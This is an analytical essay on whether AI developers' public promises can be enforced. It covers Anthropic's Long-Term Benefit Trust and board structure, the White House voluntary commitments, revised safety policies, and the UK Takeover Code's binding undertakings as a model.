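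It is unclear who could make the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust act. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. The company can enforce its terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the public cannot. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, only the company and those shareholders, whom the trust is meant to restrain, would be entitled to complain.

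Morley and colleagues also describe three ways to change the trust, as they stood in 2023:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time.

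Anthropic defended the last route as a "failsafe" for an experiment, since a new kind of body rarely works perfectly at first. That is a fair reason to allow amendments, but investors who dislike the trust's decisions are also the most likely to call the experiment a failure. An earlier charter required, among other things, the consent of a majority of the founders' voting shares, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, so outside investors could not have acted alone.

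Much of the arrangement was still secret shortly before the share sale. Loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another forum post, had warned that such an agreement could leave the trustees without real power even if its drafters meant well. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does without seeing the agreement.

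### What the share sale changed

Before the sale, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. Now the founders normally decide the first three seats through a special voting share. The trust still elects four directors, so it formally keeps its majority.

The trust has less control over one of those four seats. When it appoints a director to that seat, or removes one without cause, the board's nominating committee can object and refer the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The trust then has three seats that it fills alone, the founders have three, and the employees could decide the seventh. This may be what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which lists as a main finding that the founders can overrule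 the trust with the employees' help.

The founders have some influence over when such a vote takes place. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

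Anthropic's employees might defend its mission, since many joined because of it, but they also own shares. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests that employees could side with their financial interests in a crisis. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board was gone. The directors had acted within their legal rights, but they lost because the company could not work without its staff, whose shares were about to become very valuable in a planned sale.

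If the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Once that share lapses, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for investors to replace directors quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the filing also covers what happens if it disappears. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, and again only shareholders could enforce them.

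Anthropic's structure therefore protects the company's leaders well against investors who want more profit. It does less to protect the public against the leaders, since the founders and the trustees answer mainly to themselves. The defence is that the founders are unusually committed to the mission, and their pledges to give away most of their equity are some evidence of this. But then the public is relying on the character of seven people, which the structure was supposed to make unnecessary.

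### Members of the public

A customer can sue a company over misleading advertising, and California once allowed anyone to sue on behalf of the public. Marc Kasky, an activist who had lost nothing himself, used that law in 1998 to sue Nike, claiming that it had lied about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court ruled in 2002 that the case could go ahead, and Nike settled the next year by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. In 2004 the state's voters changed the law so that a private person can sue only if they lost money or property because of the false statement.

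Someone who subscribed to an AI service because its developer promised to share its profits might meet that test. The likely remedy would be a refund. People who never became customers, including most of the people the promises describe, would have no claim.

Outsiders can still ask an official to act. The attorney general of California can allow a private person to sue a charity in the state's name. The letters about OpenAI's restructuring worked without a lawsuit because the officials who received them had power over a deal the company wanted.

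### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting unpublished weights, and helping people recognize content made by AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. No law required the companies to comply, and nobody was assigned to check whether they did.

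*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) broke the eight White House commitments down into specific actions and scored all 16 companies on whether public evidence showed they had taken those actions. The average score was a little above 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

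The scores depend on public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights carefully and told nobody would get a zero. Secrecy is somewhat justified there, since a detailed account of security measures could help thieves. It is less justified for the other commitments, several of which were promises to publish something. The companies had not promised to prove that they kept their commitments, and many offered no proof. The scores therefore measure what the public could verify much better than they measure what companies did.

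Companies have also rewritten their own safety policies. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as taking the same position on slowing down the most advanced AI. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protection. In February 2025, Google deleted a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

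These are cases of time inconsistency. The companies' reasons have some merit, since a unilateral pause hurts a company more and achieves less as its competitors catch up. But the companies knew in 2023 that they had competitors, and each could later decide alone that circumstances had changed. The risk to their reputations did not stop them. Anthropic held the largest share sale in history nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, so investors, at least, did not punish it much.

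### When public promises bind

Britain's system for promises that companies make to the public during takeovers grew out of two controversial bids. In 2010 the American food company Kraft said it would keep a Cadbury chocolate factory near Bristol open if it bought Cadbury, then announced the closure within days of completing the purchase. The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British companies, could only criticize Kraft publicly. In 2014 the drug company Pfizer made promises about British research jobs in its bid for AstraZeneca, and politicians asked who would enforce them. The bid failed, and the Panel changed its rulebook, the Takeover Code, the following January.

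A bidder must now choose between two kinds of statement. A statement of intention must be accurate and have reasonable grounds when the bidder makes it. If the bidder changes its mind in the first year, it must publicly explain why. A post-offer undertaking is a binding promise. The bidder must consult the Panel beforehand, label it as an undertaking, say how long it lasts, and word it so that anyone can judge objectively whether the bidder has complied. The bidder must also state any exceptions at the outset and cannot make the promise depend on its directors' opinion.

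The company then reports to the Panel in writing every year. The Panel can require an independent supervisor to monitor compliance, and it can ask a court to order the company to comply. Employees and other members of the public cannot sue for damages over a breach, but they don't need to, because the Panel has the information and power to act. This system addresses most of the weaknesses in the American arrangements. For example, Moderna could not have used its notice about forward-looking statements to qualify an undertaking, because it would have had to state any exception in the undertaking itself.

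SoftBank gave the first post-offer undertakings under the UK Takeover Code in 2016, when it bought the chip designer Arm for £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years, and in 2021 it reported that it had done so. The size of the workforce was easy to check, and SoftBank wanted Arm to grow in any case, so it probably had little to gain from breaking its promise.

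The system binds companies only to what they choose to promise. When Melrose, an investment company, took over the engineering group GKN in 2018, it undertook to keep its headquarters and stock-market listing in Britain and to spend at least 2.2% of sales on research, all for five years. It gave no undertaking about individual factories, so the Panel had nothing to enforce when GKN announced in 2021 that it would close a car-parts plant in Birmingham with more than 500 workers.

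AI developers make most of their promises outside takeovers, so applying a similar system to them would require a new law and a regulator with authority over the companies. Developers would also need a reason to make binding promises. Bidders give undertakings because they want shareholders and politicians to accept a deal, and OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's conditions for much the same reason. A developer that wants nothing from the government could label all its promises statements of intention, though the public would at least know what kind of promise it had received.

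The length of the promise would matter even more for an AI developer than it did for Arm. In March 2022, about six months after SoftBank's undertakings expired, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. A five-year promise made by an AI developer today could expire before it had extreme profits to share.
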